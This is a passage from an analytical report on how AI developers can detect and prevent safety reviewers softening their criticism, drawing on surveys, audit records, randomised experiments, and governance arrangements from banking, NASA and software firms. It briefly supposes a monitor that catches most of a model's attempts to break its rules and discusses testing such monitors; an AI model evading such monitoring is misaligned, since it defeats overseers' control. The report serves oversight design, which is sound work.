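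1. Think of the last review you finished. Did you have a concern that you left out of your written comments, or put more mildly than you thought it deserved?
2. If so, what did you expect to happen if you wrote down exactly what you thought?
3. During that review, what did you need from the author team, then or in the following three months, that they could have delayed or refused?
4. Did anyone ask you to change or remove a comment before the file reached the person who signed off? What did it say before and after?
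5. When did you last raise an objection that could have stopped the next step? What happened to the objection, and how did people treat you afterwards?
6. In the last review of your team's work, was there a weakness you knew about that the reviewers didn't find or didn't press?

The third question would uncover Ruth's need for the engineers, which all three standards could easily miss. The second helps distinguish causes such as "they would have been upset" and "I would have lost my place in the queue for computers". The fifth should go to everyone, including people who say they have never raised such an objection, because a long-serving reviewer who never has is worth talking to further.

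Author teams often know their work's faults better than the reviewers do, so their answers to the sixth question offer a partial check on what reviewers report. But the teams have an obvious reason to keep quiet, and a yes wouldn't show whether the reviewer missed the weakness or let it pass.

### Small teams, missing answers and fear

The more specific a question is, the harder it is to keep the person who answers it anonymous. If only three people reviewed a model, a manager who reads that "one reviewer held back a concern about the monitoring tests" can probably guess who it was. Even with names removed, a table that splits an eight-person team's answers by job title and length of service may leave one person alone in a row.

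A company could ask an outside body to collect the answers, pool a year's reviews, and release results only for groups of, say, ten or more. This would protect respondents better, but managers who learned that reviewers hold back would not know which review to reopen.

Randomised response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, offers stronger protection. In one simple version, each reviewer secretly tosses a coin before answering whether she held back a concern. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but the company can still estimate the share who held back. If a share π of reviewers did so, the expected share of yes answers, λ, is:

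λ = 1/2 + π/2, so π = 2λ − 1

If 65% say yes, for example, the estimate is that 30% held back. The drawback is that the coin adds a lot of noise. The standard error of the estimate is:

2 · √(λ(1 − λ)/n)

With 400 reviewers, this is about 5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between about 20% and 40%. With 20 reviewers, it is about 21 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to around 70%. The technique is therefore least precise in small teams, which need it most, and few AI developers are likely to have hundreds of safety reviewers.

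Survey results can also mislead when some reviewers don't reply. Suppose a company surveys 60 reviewers, 36 reply, and nine of those, or 25%, say they held back a concern. The true figure for all 60 could be anywhere from 15% (nine reviewers), if none of the 24 who didn't reply held anything back, to 55% (33 reviewers), if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow that range, because frightened reviewers may stay silent and those with a grievance may be especially keen to reply.

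The mailing list also leaves out people who have resigned, some perhaps because nobody listened to them. Interviewing former staff would help, unless non-disparagement agreements stop them from talking. They may be franker than current employees because they no longer need the author team's goodwill. Some will also be bitter, so it is worth checking their accounts against the file.

Fear can make survey results look better as conditions get worse. Boeing's survey was informative because many of its certification staff were willing to report pressure. If a later survey had found half as much reported pressure, the reason could have been that managers had eased off or that employees had stopped trusting the survey. A company can look for signs of lost trust by asking employees whether they believed their answers were confidential and by tracking the response rate. A survey taken at OpenAI now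 would be hard to compare with one taken before the October dismissals, because employees might have become more cautious about answering, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Even a fearless and honest reviewer can only report that she softened her judgment if she is aware of it. If she has persuaded herself that weak tests are adequate, her answers won't reveal it. To detect this, someone without her ties to the developer has to judge the same tests.

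## How can review records and experiments reveal softened criticism?

Comparing a reviewer's first draft with the final version can show whether her criticism was softened. In 2014 The Washington Post compared drafts and final versions of 12 audits by the inspector general of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. More than 400 negative references in the drafts were missing from the final versions, according to POGO, a non-profit that monitors the US government. Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014) described an audit that questioned whether USAID could legally pay the Egyptian government $4.6 million to free 16 workers from American organisations. The audit shrank from 21 pages to nine and lost its critical findings.

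Such a change doesn't prove that anyone softened a criticism. Amwal Al Ghad's *USAID Tamped Down Internal Criticism Over Egypt Work* reported a State Department spokeswoman's statement that the draft on Egypt had contained "inaccuracies", which a meeting had cleared up. To tell whether the draft was corrected or softened, an outsider would need the drafts, the reason for each change, and an independent opinion on whether the missing findings were right. An AI developer could routinely keep the drafts and reasons, but for the independent opinion it would need people without ties to the author team to judge the same work.

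### What a company would need to record

Most of the necessary information already exists somewhere in the company during a review, though perhaps only in chat messages and people's memories.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's first comments, saved before she talks to the author team | What she wrote before anyone could persuade or press her |
| Her final comments | Whether the criticism became milder |
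| The severity of each comment, graded by someone who doesn't know who wrote it | Whether "could be clearer" has replaced "proves nothing" |
| Changes to the work | Whether she dropped a criticism because the team had fixed the fault |
| Objections that a manager overruled | Whether she kept quiet or objected and lost |
| Time allowed for the review | Whether haste explains a thin set of comments |
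| Ties between reviewer and author team, including help she will need and reviews that their units owe each other | Whether milder comments go with particular ties |

Comparing first and final comments would miss criticism that a reviewer softened before writing anything. Hiding the author team's name until she submits her first comments might help. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes a computer science conference that hid authors' names until reviewers had submitted their first reviews, then revealed the names and let reviewers make changes. If a company did the same and comments became milder mainly when the name was a friend's, it would have good reason to investigate further.

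### Three ways to get a low objection rate

A hypothetical developer has teams in London, Paris and Tokyo. Each team submits 100 packages for review, where a package is the file of evidence for one decision. Reviewers raise blocking objections to three packages from each team.

In London, the work was good, and only three packages had serious faults. The Paris team showed its reviewers early drafts and fixed 20 serious faults before the formal reviews began. In Tokyo, the reviewers noticed serious faults in 20 packages but raised objections to only three of those packages.

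A record of early drafts and changes would identify Paris, because the faults would appear in the old versions but not the new ones. London and Tokyo would still look the same, with few criticisms and few changes, so someone has to examine the packages again to tell the two apart.

Soft reports can also result from badly designed procedures. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security withdrew 13 reports on how FEMA, the government's emergency agency, had responded to disasters. Staff had come to think of them as "feel good" reports, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Watchdog Issues Unusual Retraction of 13 FEMA Reports* (2019). An internal review blamed poorly communicated standards, a lack of criteria for an effective response, and formulaic drafting, problems that assigning auditors with no ties to FEMA would not have fixed.

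Records of disagreement are also informative if an organisation keeps each reviewer's opinion separate. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the published files on 174 new drugs that the agency approved between 2011 and 2015. It found at least one internal disagreement in 42 files, and in 12 of them the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug. So reviewers do put serious objections in writing, at least in an agency that has to publish them.

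Only 18 of the 155 individual disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline. Close colleagues may have gone easy on each other, but people with the same training may also agree more often. MacGregor and colleagues couldn't count disagreements that nobody wrote down, and they looked only at approved drugs. They also questioned whether disagreements would remain visible once the agency replaced its separate reviews with a single integrated one. An AI developer that merges everyone's comments into one agreed report would lose its record of who disagreed.

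### Testing for reciprocity

If two units practise mutual forbearance, each should be gentler with the other than we would expect from its usual strictness and the quality of the other's work. Suppose units at a company raise blocking objections in 20% of reviews on average. The security unit objects in 30% of its reviews, and other units object to the training unit's work 25% of the time. If we add these two differences, 10 and 5 percentage points, to the average, we would expect the security unit to object to about 35% of the training unit's packages.

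If a reviewing unit objects to only one of the training unit's ten submissions, it looks lenient, but a unit with a true objection rate of 35% would object to one or none about 9% of the time by chance. The case for reciprocity is stronger if the training unit is just as unexpectedly gentle when it reviews the other unit's work, and if many other pairs show the same pattern.

Koster (2020), in *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates*, sets out a statistical model that can make this comparison for all pairs at once. He designed it for records of how often one party did something to another, out of the number of opportunities, such as an ecologist's notes on which animals help each other. Blocking objections out of completed reviews have the same form. If p is the probability that unit A objects to a package from unit B, a simplified version of the model is:

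log(p/(1 − p)) = α + a + b + u + d

Here α is the general level of objections, a is A's usual strictness, and b is how much criticism B's work usually draws. The term u belongs to the pair and is the same when B reviews A, while d covers whatever else affects A's reviews of B. Reciprocity is the share of the remaining variation that the two directions have in common:

ρ = σ²ᵤ/(σ²ᵤ + σ²_d + 3.29)

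σ²ᵤ and σ²_d are the variances of u and d, and 3.29 is a standard allowance for chance in a yes-or-no outcome. If σ²ᵤ is 1 and σ²_d is 0.5, for example, ρ is about 0.21. Koster's full model also lets reciprocity vary with a characteristic of the pair. A company could use this to test whether reciprocity is stronger between units that expect to review each other again soon, as the forbearance game predicts.

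In this model ρ can't be negative, so a small positive value means little. The model also estimates a separate effect for every pair, which requires many reviews. The term b accounts for the average quality of B's work but not for the quality of a particular package. If A reviewed B's best packages, it would look lenient even if its reviews were accurate. Correcting for this requires a quality score from someone outside both units.

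Even with such a score, a high ρ might mean that the two units are friends, or that they do similar work and understand each other's difficulties. The order of events can help distinguish these explanations from retaliation. If the training unit raises a serious objection in March and the security unit is suddenly harsh about an equally good package in April, retaliation becomes more likely, although the objection could also have ended a friendship.

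Poor data can hide reciprocity. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks* (2026) examines help between people in different households. Its estimates of reciprocity were much lower when based on single reports of who had helped whom than when corrected for reporting errors. Careless grading of severity could hide reciprocity too. According to the study, these estimates can also change size and even sign when researchers account for more characteristics, such as kinship.

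Rivals may instead mark each other's work down. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) offers a test for this when people rank each other's work and benefit if their own ranks higher. The test calculates how much each reviewer's ranking helped her own submission compared with a random ranking. It can detect manipulation better if impartial people have ranked the same work.

### Reviewing the same work again

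In a blind re-review, people without ties to the author team judge a package again without seeing the original comments. Suppose a company does this with 40 packages and gets the following results.

| Invented example | Original reviewer raised a blocking objection | Original reviewer raised none |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reviewer finds a blocking fault | 2 | 8 |
| Re-reviewer finds none | 0 | 30 |

If the re-reviewers are right, the original reviewers caught two of the ten faulty packages, a catch rate of 20%. With only ten packages, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 56%.

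Whether the original reviewers were really milder depends on the eight packages about which the two groups disagreed. If the groups were equally strict, either would be as likely as the other to be the one objecting, as in a coin toss. The probability that all eight disagreements would go the same way, in either direction, is:

2 · (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The number of disagreements alone would not have shown this, because competent reviewers often disagree. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that they reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, compared with 20% for the two groups in the invented example. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the surprise when the committees in a similar 2014 experiment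 agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted.

Food inspectors disagree even more. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment in the county that includes Seattle, where pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they saw the same conditions. A company would therefore learn very little if it reviewed its packages again and found only that opinions differed.

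In the invented example, the gap is real, but its cause is unknown. The original reviewers may have held back criticism, lacked the skill to see the faults, or had only three days for work that took the re-reviewers three weeks. The re-reviewers may also have been too strict, because no launch depended on their findings.

The records can rule out some of these explanations. If a fault appears in the original reviewer's first comments but not in her final ones, she noticed it. The company could also re-review packages whose original reviewers had no ties to the author team. If the gap is just as wide for those packages, the ties probably didn't cause it.

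### Letting a lottery choose the reviewer

Random assignment is a better way to find out whether ties matter. Suppose a lottery sends 50 of 100 packages to reviewers with ties to the author team and 50 to reviewers without. Reviewers with ties raise blocking objections to five packages, or 10%, and the others to 14, or 28%. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of:

0.18 ± 1.96 · √(0.10 · 0.90/50 + 0.28 · 0.72/50)

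This ranges from about 3 to 33 points. Because the assignment was made by lottery, as with the Spanish promotion committees, the company can attribute the difference to it. Both groups also worked under the same deadlines with real launches at stake, conditions that a later re-review can't reproduce.

However, the assignment changes more than friendship or dependence, because reviewers with ties to a team may also know more about its work, which could make them less likely to object. The company could reduce this problem by giving each reviewer some packages from teams she has ties to and some from teams she doesn't, then comparing her reviews of the two groups, much as the Gujarat researchers compared each audit firm with itself.

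The result also doesn't show which group was right. Reviewers without ties may have found nine more dangerous packages, or they may have misunderstood nine sound ones and held them up.

### Planted faults and later adjudication

A company could test whether reviewers soften criticism by giving them packages with known faults. For example, it could alter a copy of a real package so that the cases used to test a monitoring program also appear in its training data, which means the program's high score proves little. It would send this copy at random to reviewers with and without ties. It should also send some sound packages, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

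Reviewers miss many faults, so missing a planted one doesn't by itself show that a reviewer softened their criticism. In one test, researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers spotted about 2.6 to 3 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. It is therefore more useful to compare groups of reviewers. If reviewers with ties catch 15% of the planted faults and equally skilled reviewers without ties catch 35%, lack of skill can't explain the gap.

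Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece listed its author's job level as very junior or very senior, and whether it said that the author had used AI.

Reviewers rated identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it. The AI label made no detectable difference. Yet reviewers wrote roughly as many comments for senior authors as for junior ones, so a company that only counted comments would have missed the bias.

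Some engineers wrote no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the researchers began requiring at least one. These engineers may have missed the bugs, or not bothered to report them because the review had no consequences. The engineers also didn't know the supposed authors, so the experiment tests the influence of status, not of friendship or dependence.

Experiments can help explain patterns in review records. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior ones of meeting strong pushback. Senior engineers may have written better code, and the records couldn't fully settle whether this explained the gap. Butler and colleagues compared the gap with their own experimental results and suggest that bias could account for roughly a third of it. They call this an illustration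 because the two studies measured different things.

Where planting faults isn't practical, a company can ask experts to decide afterwards who was right. In the lottery example, they would examine all 19 objections without knowing who had raised them. If they uphold all five from reviewers with ties and 12 of the 14 from the others, the reviewers with ties probably let several dangerous packages through. If they uphold all five but only five of the 14, the reviewers without ties found no more real faults than the others and caused nine needless delays. The experts should also check some packages that drew no objection, because both groups may have missed the same fault.

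Later decisions by a court gave a striking result for the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over benefits for former soldiers. For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and staff lawyers checked them for errors before release. The Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were between 91% and 95% accurate. But when the checkers had passed a decision as free of errors and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. (SIEPR is an economic policy institute at Stanford University.)

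People are more likely to appeal bad decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all approved drafts were wrong. Random selection allowed a fairer test. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

They concluded from internal records that the checks were probably ineffective by design. The Board wanted a high accuracy score, which affected its funding, and every error the checkers recorded would have lowered that score. The same could happen at an AI developer that judged its safety unit by how rarely re-reviewers disagreed with it. The unit would have a reason to choose lenient re-reviewers or to define a "blocking fault" narrowly.

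### Google's experiment with anonymous authors

In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues at Google tested whether blind review, in which reviewers don't know whose work they are judging, was feasible in everyday code review. They gave volunteers a browser extension that hid the author's name. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, they report on 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers, along with a randomly chosen control group who could see the names.

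In ordinary reviews, the engineers correctly guessed the author 77% of the time. They usually recognised the part of the code or the type of change, or had already talked to the author. Most code reviews at Google are between teammates, so this isn't surprising.

The exception was "readability" reviews, which check whether code follows good practice in a particular programming language. Google picks the reviewers at random from a pool that can include hundreds of engineers, and they guessed the author only 5% of the time. Conference reviewers, who often judge strangers' work, also usually fail to identify the authors. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) found that between 74% and 90% of reviews at three software conferences contained no correct guess.

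Anonymity therefore seems to fail among colleagues who know each other's work, which is where a company would need it most. An AI developer may have only a few teams that could have trained a particular model, so a reviewer could probably identify the team from the first page of the file. Re-reviewers from a distant part of the company would be less likely to recognise the team.

Hiding names did not noticeably slow the reviews. Engineers in both groups took longer during the study than before or after it, perhaps because they knew they were being studied. The researchers also counted how often engineers later had to undo an approved change, and found no sign that anonymous reviews were worse.

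Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't test whether anonymity made reviews less biased, which they thought would require a larger study. Some of the engineers' own accounts suggest that anonymity may have helped. When asked about the main benefit of anonymous review, about a third of those who answered said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise. One admitted being more willing to approve a trusted colleague's change without fully understanding it. But slightly more people said they had noticed no benefit or weren't sure of one, often because they knew who the author was anyway.

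### Few releases and private conversations

A developer with 12 major releases a year would take more than eight years to collect the 100 packages in the lottery example. Even then, it would have about a one in three chance of missing a true difference of 18 points. After one year, with six releases in each group, four objections in one group and none in the other would not be clear evidence of a difference (p is about 0.06). Smaller decisions, such as changes to a single safeguard, would provide more cases, but reviewers who are frank about small matters may still hold back when a launch is at stake.

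Planted faults have practical problems too. Someone must keep the faulty package from reaching the person who signs off on the real model. The reviewer must also believe that the package came from the team she has ties to, which means the team must take part in the deception or at least tolerate it. Once reviewers know that such tests exist, they may look for the kinds of faults that testers tend to plant and neglect others. A reviewer may also be less open with her employer after discovering that it tested her.

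The hardest limit to overcome is that people can move their criticism out of the record. At USAID, some findings cut from audits went into confidential letters to senior officials. This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Engineers in Google's experiment often talked outside the review system, sometimes just because it was quicker than exchanging written comments. If an AI developer compared first and final comments, a cautious reviewer could call the author team before writing anything, and her first and final comments would match. The company could forbid such calls until she had filed her first comments, but it would then lose some early conversations like those in which the Paris team learned of its 20 faults.

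## Which internal arrangements protect reviewers, and what do they cost?

If a company finds that its reviewers hold back, it can change who they report to, who influences their pay, what they can see and what happens when they object. Each change relieves only some of the pressures on reviewers. For example, moving a reviewer to another department won't end her friendship with the author team's leader, and giving her the logs won't protect her job. AI developers don't seem to have published trials of any of these arrangements, so the evidence comes mostly from banks, governments and spaceflight.

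### What bank regulators call "effective challenge"

Banks use statistical models, for example, to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. Validation is a check of a model by people who didn't build it, ideally before the bank relies on it. In 2011, US regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. The wording appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the version from the FDIC, which insures bank deposits.

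In this account, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who lacks any one of them can't do much. Boeing's chief project engineer had the influence to reject MCAS but, according to House investigators, didn't fully understand it. Ed Pierson understood what was going wrong in the factory but couldn't halt production.

The regulators treated independence as a means to an end. Validators should have no stake in whether a model passes, but a separate reporting line only supports their independence, which supervisors should judge by "actions and outcomes". The regulators would accept a pattern of the bank changing models after validation as evidence that validators had influence. An AI developer could keep a similar list of launches it delayed or safeguards it rebuilt because a reviewer objected.

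On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which now requires expertise, sufficient independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. But supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validation is complete, ideally with limits or closer monitoring. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so it sets no standard for the models that AI developers review, even when a bank uses them.

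The new text also makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisational structure. This fits the evidence that a good structure doesn't guarantee candour, but it could also give a bank an excuse to move its validators closer to the people whose models they check.

### A separate reporting line and budget

A head of research who manages both the author team and its reviewer can reward the reviewer for an easy review. The research head loses that power if the reviewer reports to the board or a risk executive instead and the reviewer's unit has its own budget. The reviewer may still need the research head's engineers, and may also hear about projects later, which Chowdhury saw as the drawback of having ethics teams outside the product group.

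NASA adopted this kind of separation after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the possible damage, but managers didn't pursue them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme for resources.

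The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and have the sole power to grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the schedule or costs. NASA first gave these powers to selected engineers under its chief engineer. It later divided these powers among engineering, safety and health specialists who aren't funded by the projects they oversee.

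The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the next flight of the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. The reviewers' independence brought their objection into the open and made clear who had accepted the risk, but it didn't stop the launch.

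NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about:

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit for damage, so even a real improvement might have had little to do with the new reporting lines.

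The main cost of a separate review unit is paying for a second group of specialists who could otherwise be building or protecting models. Management can also quietly undo the separation by leaving posts empty or cutting the unit's budget in a year when nothing has gone wrong. This would be harder if only the board could cut the budget or dismiss the unit's head.

### Pay and promotion outside the author team's influence

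The 2011 bank guidance advised banks to tie validators' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their work and how critical and unbiased it was. The 2026 text's sections on validation and governance don't repeat this advice.

A company that pays reviewers for the quality of their work has to measure that quality. Paying for objections will lead reviewers to object to sound work, and paying for agreement with later re-reviews risks the lenient checking seen at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The researchers in Gujarat could tie pay to accuracy because engineers remeasured the chimneys. The nearest equivalent for a safety review is a blind re-review of a random sample chosen by someone outside the safety unit, which is expensive.

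Reviewers who are paid separately still share the interest that everyone at the company has in a successful launch. A developer could pay them in cash instead of shares, but it would probably have to offer a lot, because good researchers can get shares from a competitor or from another team at the same company.

Promotion is harder to protect than pay. The leader of an author team may have no formal say in a reviewer's promotion but can still tell a colleague on the promotion committee that the reviewer is difficult to work with. The committee could refuse to hear from teams the reviewer has reviewed, except through written comments about particular reviews, but it would then lose some honest information about reviewers who are careless or rude.

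### Rotation and lotteries

Rotation and random assignment reduce the chance that a reviewer will soon depend on the person she is criticising. Rotation also brings in people who haven't already approved the same weak test. The fixed terms on the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board serve a similar purpose.

How much a lottery helps depends on the size of the pool. With the invented numbers used earlier (b = 2, d = 5 and δ = 0.9), two units keep going easy on each other if they meet at least once in about thirteen rounds. They still meet that often if the lottery picks one of five units each time, but not if it picks one of 20.

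The evidence for rotation alone is mixed. Short and colleagues' results on returning auditors support it, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent false reports. The next auditor also depended on the plant to hire it, so it had the same reason to be lenient. Rotating reviewers would probably bring a developer little benefit if the author team chose each new one.

A company loses expertise when it rotates reviewers. A reviewer who has followed a team for two years may remember that last year's monitor failed on long tasks, while her successor may not think to ask about it. The company can reduce this loss by pairing each newcomer with an experienced reviewer, if it has enough of both.

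A manager can also control the result of a lottery by declaring that only two people are qualified to enter it. The company should therefore set the qualifications before it knows which model is up for review, and record any change made after the draw.

### Access to logs, test results and computing power

A reviewer who can open the logs herself has less reason to stay on good terms with the engineers who would otherwise send them. The FDIC's text likewise treats a model's developer as an important source of information, but not as an objective one or one to rely on alone.

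*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a checker who sees only documents can judge whether a safeguard is well designed, but not whether it works. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends to do, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. To learn what staff actually do, a checker needs interviews and incident records. Checking a model or its technical safeguards also requires test results, system logs and sometimes access to the model itself.

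Gomez and colleagues wrote about internal auditors, but the same limits apply to a safety reviewer. Their example of a failure hidden by good paperwork is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. It had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

Wider access weakens security because each additional person who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives thieves another way to get them. A company can limit this risk by giving reviewers different levels of access, making that access temporary, and recording what they open.

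An author team can comply with an access rule and still leave a reviewer unable to assess its work properly. It might give her ten million lines of logs the day before she has to decide, or show her every result without giving her the computing power to run her own tests. A useful access rule therefore covers time and computing power as well as documents.

### Written reasons and recorded dissent

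Under NASA's procedure for disagreements, staff can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. A formal dissent goes to a higher level of management, with a written account of the facts and each side's position. The second option is useful because it lets people record a doubt without escalating it, and later readers won't mistake their cooperation for agreement.

Requiring written reasons mainly makes it harder to overrule a reviewer casually. An executive who has to write "I accept this risk because..." may reconsider, and can't later claim he wasn't told about it. A reviewer who has to explain why a test is adequate may find that she can't. The disagreements in the Food and Drug Administration's published files suggest that reviewers will record serious objections where that is normal practice.

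The same rule can lead people to leave criticism out of the record. The European Commission official who avoided written disputes with colleagues would probably have telephoned more often if every written dispute had gone to a superior. Company lawyers may also discourage blunt comments that could later appear in court. Even an assigned dissenter, such as the one in OpenAI's September guidelines, can satisfy the rule by listing only trivial faults.

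### Escalation without anyone having to ask

Automatic escalation brings a dispute to a senior manager even if the reviewer would avoid raising it for fear of a quarrel. For example, if the reviewer and the author team still disagree about a serious fault after five working days, the system could send both sides' arguments to a named executive and hold the launch until the executive decides. OpenAI's rule that an unanswered safety alert pauses a training run is similar.

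This should help most when reviewers are reluctant to deliver bad news. It helps less when the reviewer is a friend of the author, because someone still has to classify the fault as serious. Auditors in Gujarat clustered their readings just below the legal limit, and reviewers might similarly rate a suspicious number of faults just below the level that triggers escalation. A company can check its records for this pattern.

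The downside depends on how often the system raises a false alarm. If a company makes 1,000 small safety decisions a year and the rule wrongly escalates 5% of them, executives get 50 pointless disputes. They may start approving escalations unread, including the few that matter. A narrower trigger would send them fewer pointless disputes but would miss more real faults.

### Protection against retaliation

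The whistleblower rules in California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protect safety reviewers because they cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules for AI developers. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

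Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and generally inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof matters because an employer can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal.

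The law protects a reviewer from only some of what she might fear. It may not cover a comment that the monitoring tests prove little, because such a comment may not describe a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Its list of protected recipients also leaves out outside safety organisations, and part of the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals concerns contacts with them. A court also can't do much if an author team answers her messages more slowly.

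A company could go further by requiring a director, or someone else outside management, to approve any dismissal or transfer of a safety reviewer. This would make it harder to remove a bad reviewer. The company would also have to decide how to handle cases where the reasons for removal are confidential, since a secret investigation may reassure the director but not the reviewer's former colleagues.

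### A board committee that can stop a release

All of the arrangements described so far can fail if the chief executive wants to launch and can overrule everyone else. A board committee that can stop a release addresses that problem, provided it knows of any reason to stop one.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that directors from outside the company work part-time and depend on its executives for information, and that the executives may tell the directors what they want to hear. Murati's testimony that Altman misrepresented whether a model needed review describes a failure at an earlier stage, because reviewers can't warn the board about a model they have never received.

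The committee therefore needs a way to hear from reviewers directly. It could meet the head of the safety unit alone before each major release and receive the reviewers' original comments as well as management's summary. It should also decide which models need its attention, so that management can't avoid review by calling a new model a minor update.

Directors can't repeat the technical review, and a committee that asks to see everything will delay harmless decisions. Management can also rush the committee by bringing it a model the day before an announced launch. Barring the company from announcing a launch date until the committee has the file would reduce that pressure, though marketing staff would dislike the rule.

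### The three lines model and internal audit

Many large companies already divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which would suit an AI developer. The people who make the product are the first line and remain responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. Most safety reviewers would belong to the second line.

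Suppose the safety unit tells the board that a monitor catches 95% of a model's attempts to break its rules. Internal audit would ask who chose the test cases, whether anyone had doubted them, and why the doubts were missing from the final report. It wouldn't normally build a better monitor. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment.

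Schuett argues that AI developers need internal auditors because the people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and may consciously or unconsciously play down worrying results. A company that has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate also has a strong incentive to find them adequate. Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether reviews are more than a formality. They could also receive whistleblowers' reports, and would be well placed to compare reviewers' first and final comments.

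The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Gomez and colleagues compare ways of setting up an audit function at an AI developer but didn't test any of them.

The most serious objection to internal audit here is that management can capture it, which puts the auditors in the same position as the reviewers they are supposed to check. Internal audit formally reports to the board, but Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence it. An auditor may hope for a job in research, or need an executive's help to get documents. Schuett proposes adding outside scrutiny. Gomez and colleagues add that people who move into audit from a technical or safety team need a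 cooling-off period before they audit controls they recently helped to design.

Internal audit also takes time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that the delay could have been in the company's interest. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion.

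Audits are hard to time because AI development moves quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for committees and approval procedures, which change slowly, and faster or automated checks for technical safeguards. More frequent audits would also take more of the safety team's time, perhaps leaving less for its reviews.

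Suitable auditors may also be hard to find, because few people know both auditing and advanced AI. An auditor who doesn't understand the tests can confirm only that the paperwork is complete.

### What current rules require

No rule described here requires a developer to give its reviewers all of these protections. The strictest rules mostly require developers to write down their own arrangements and follow them.

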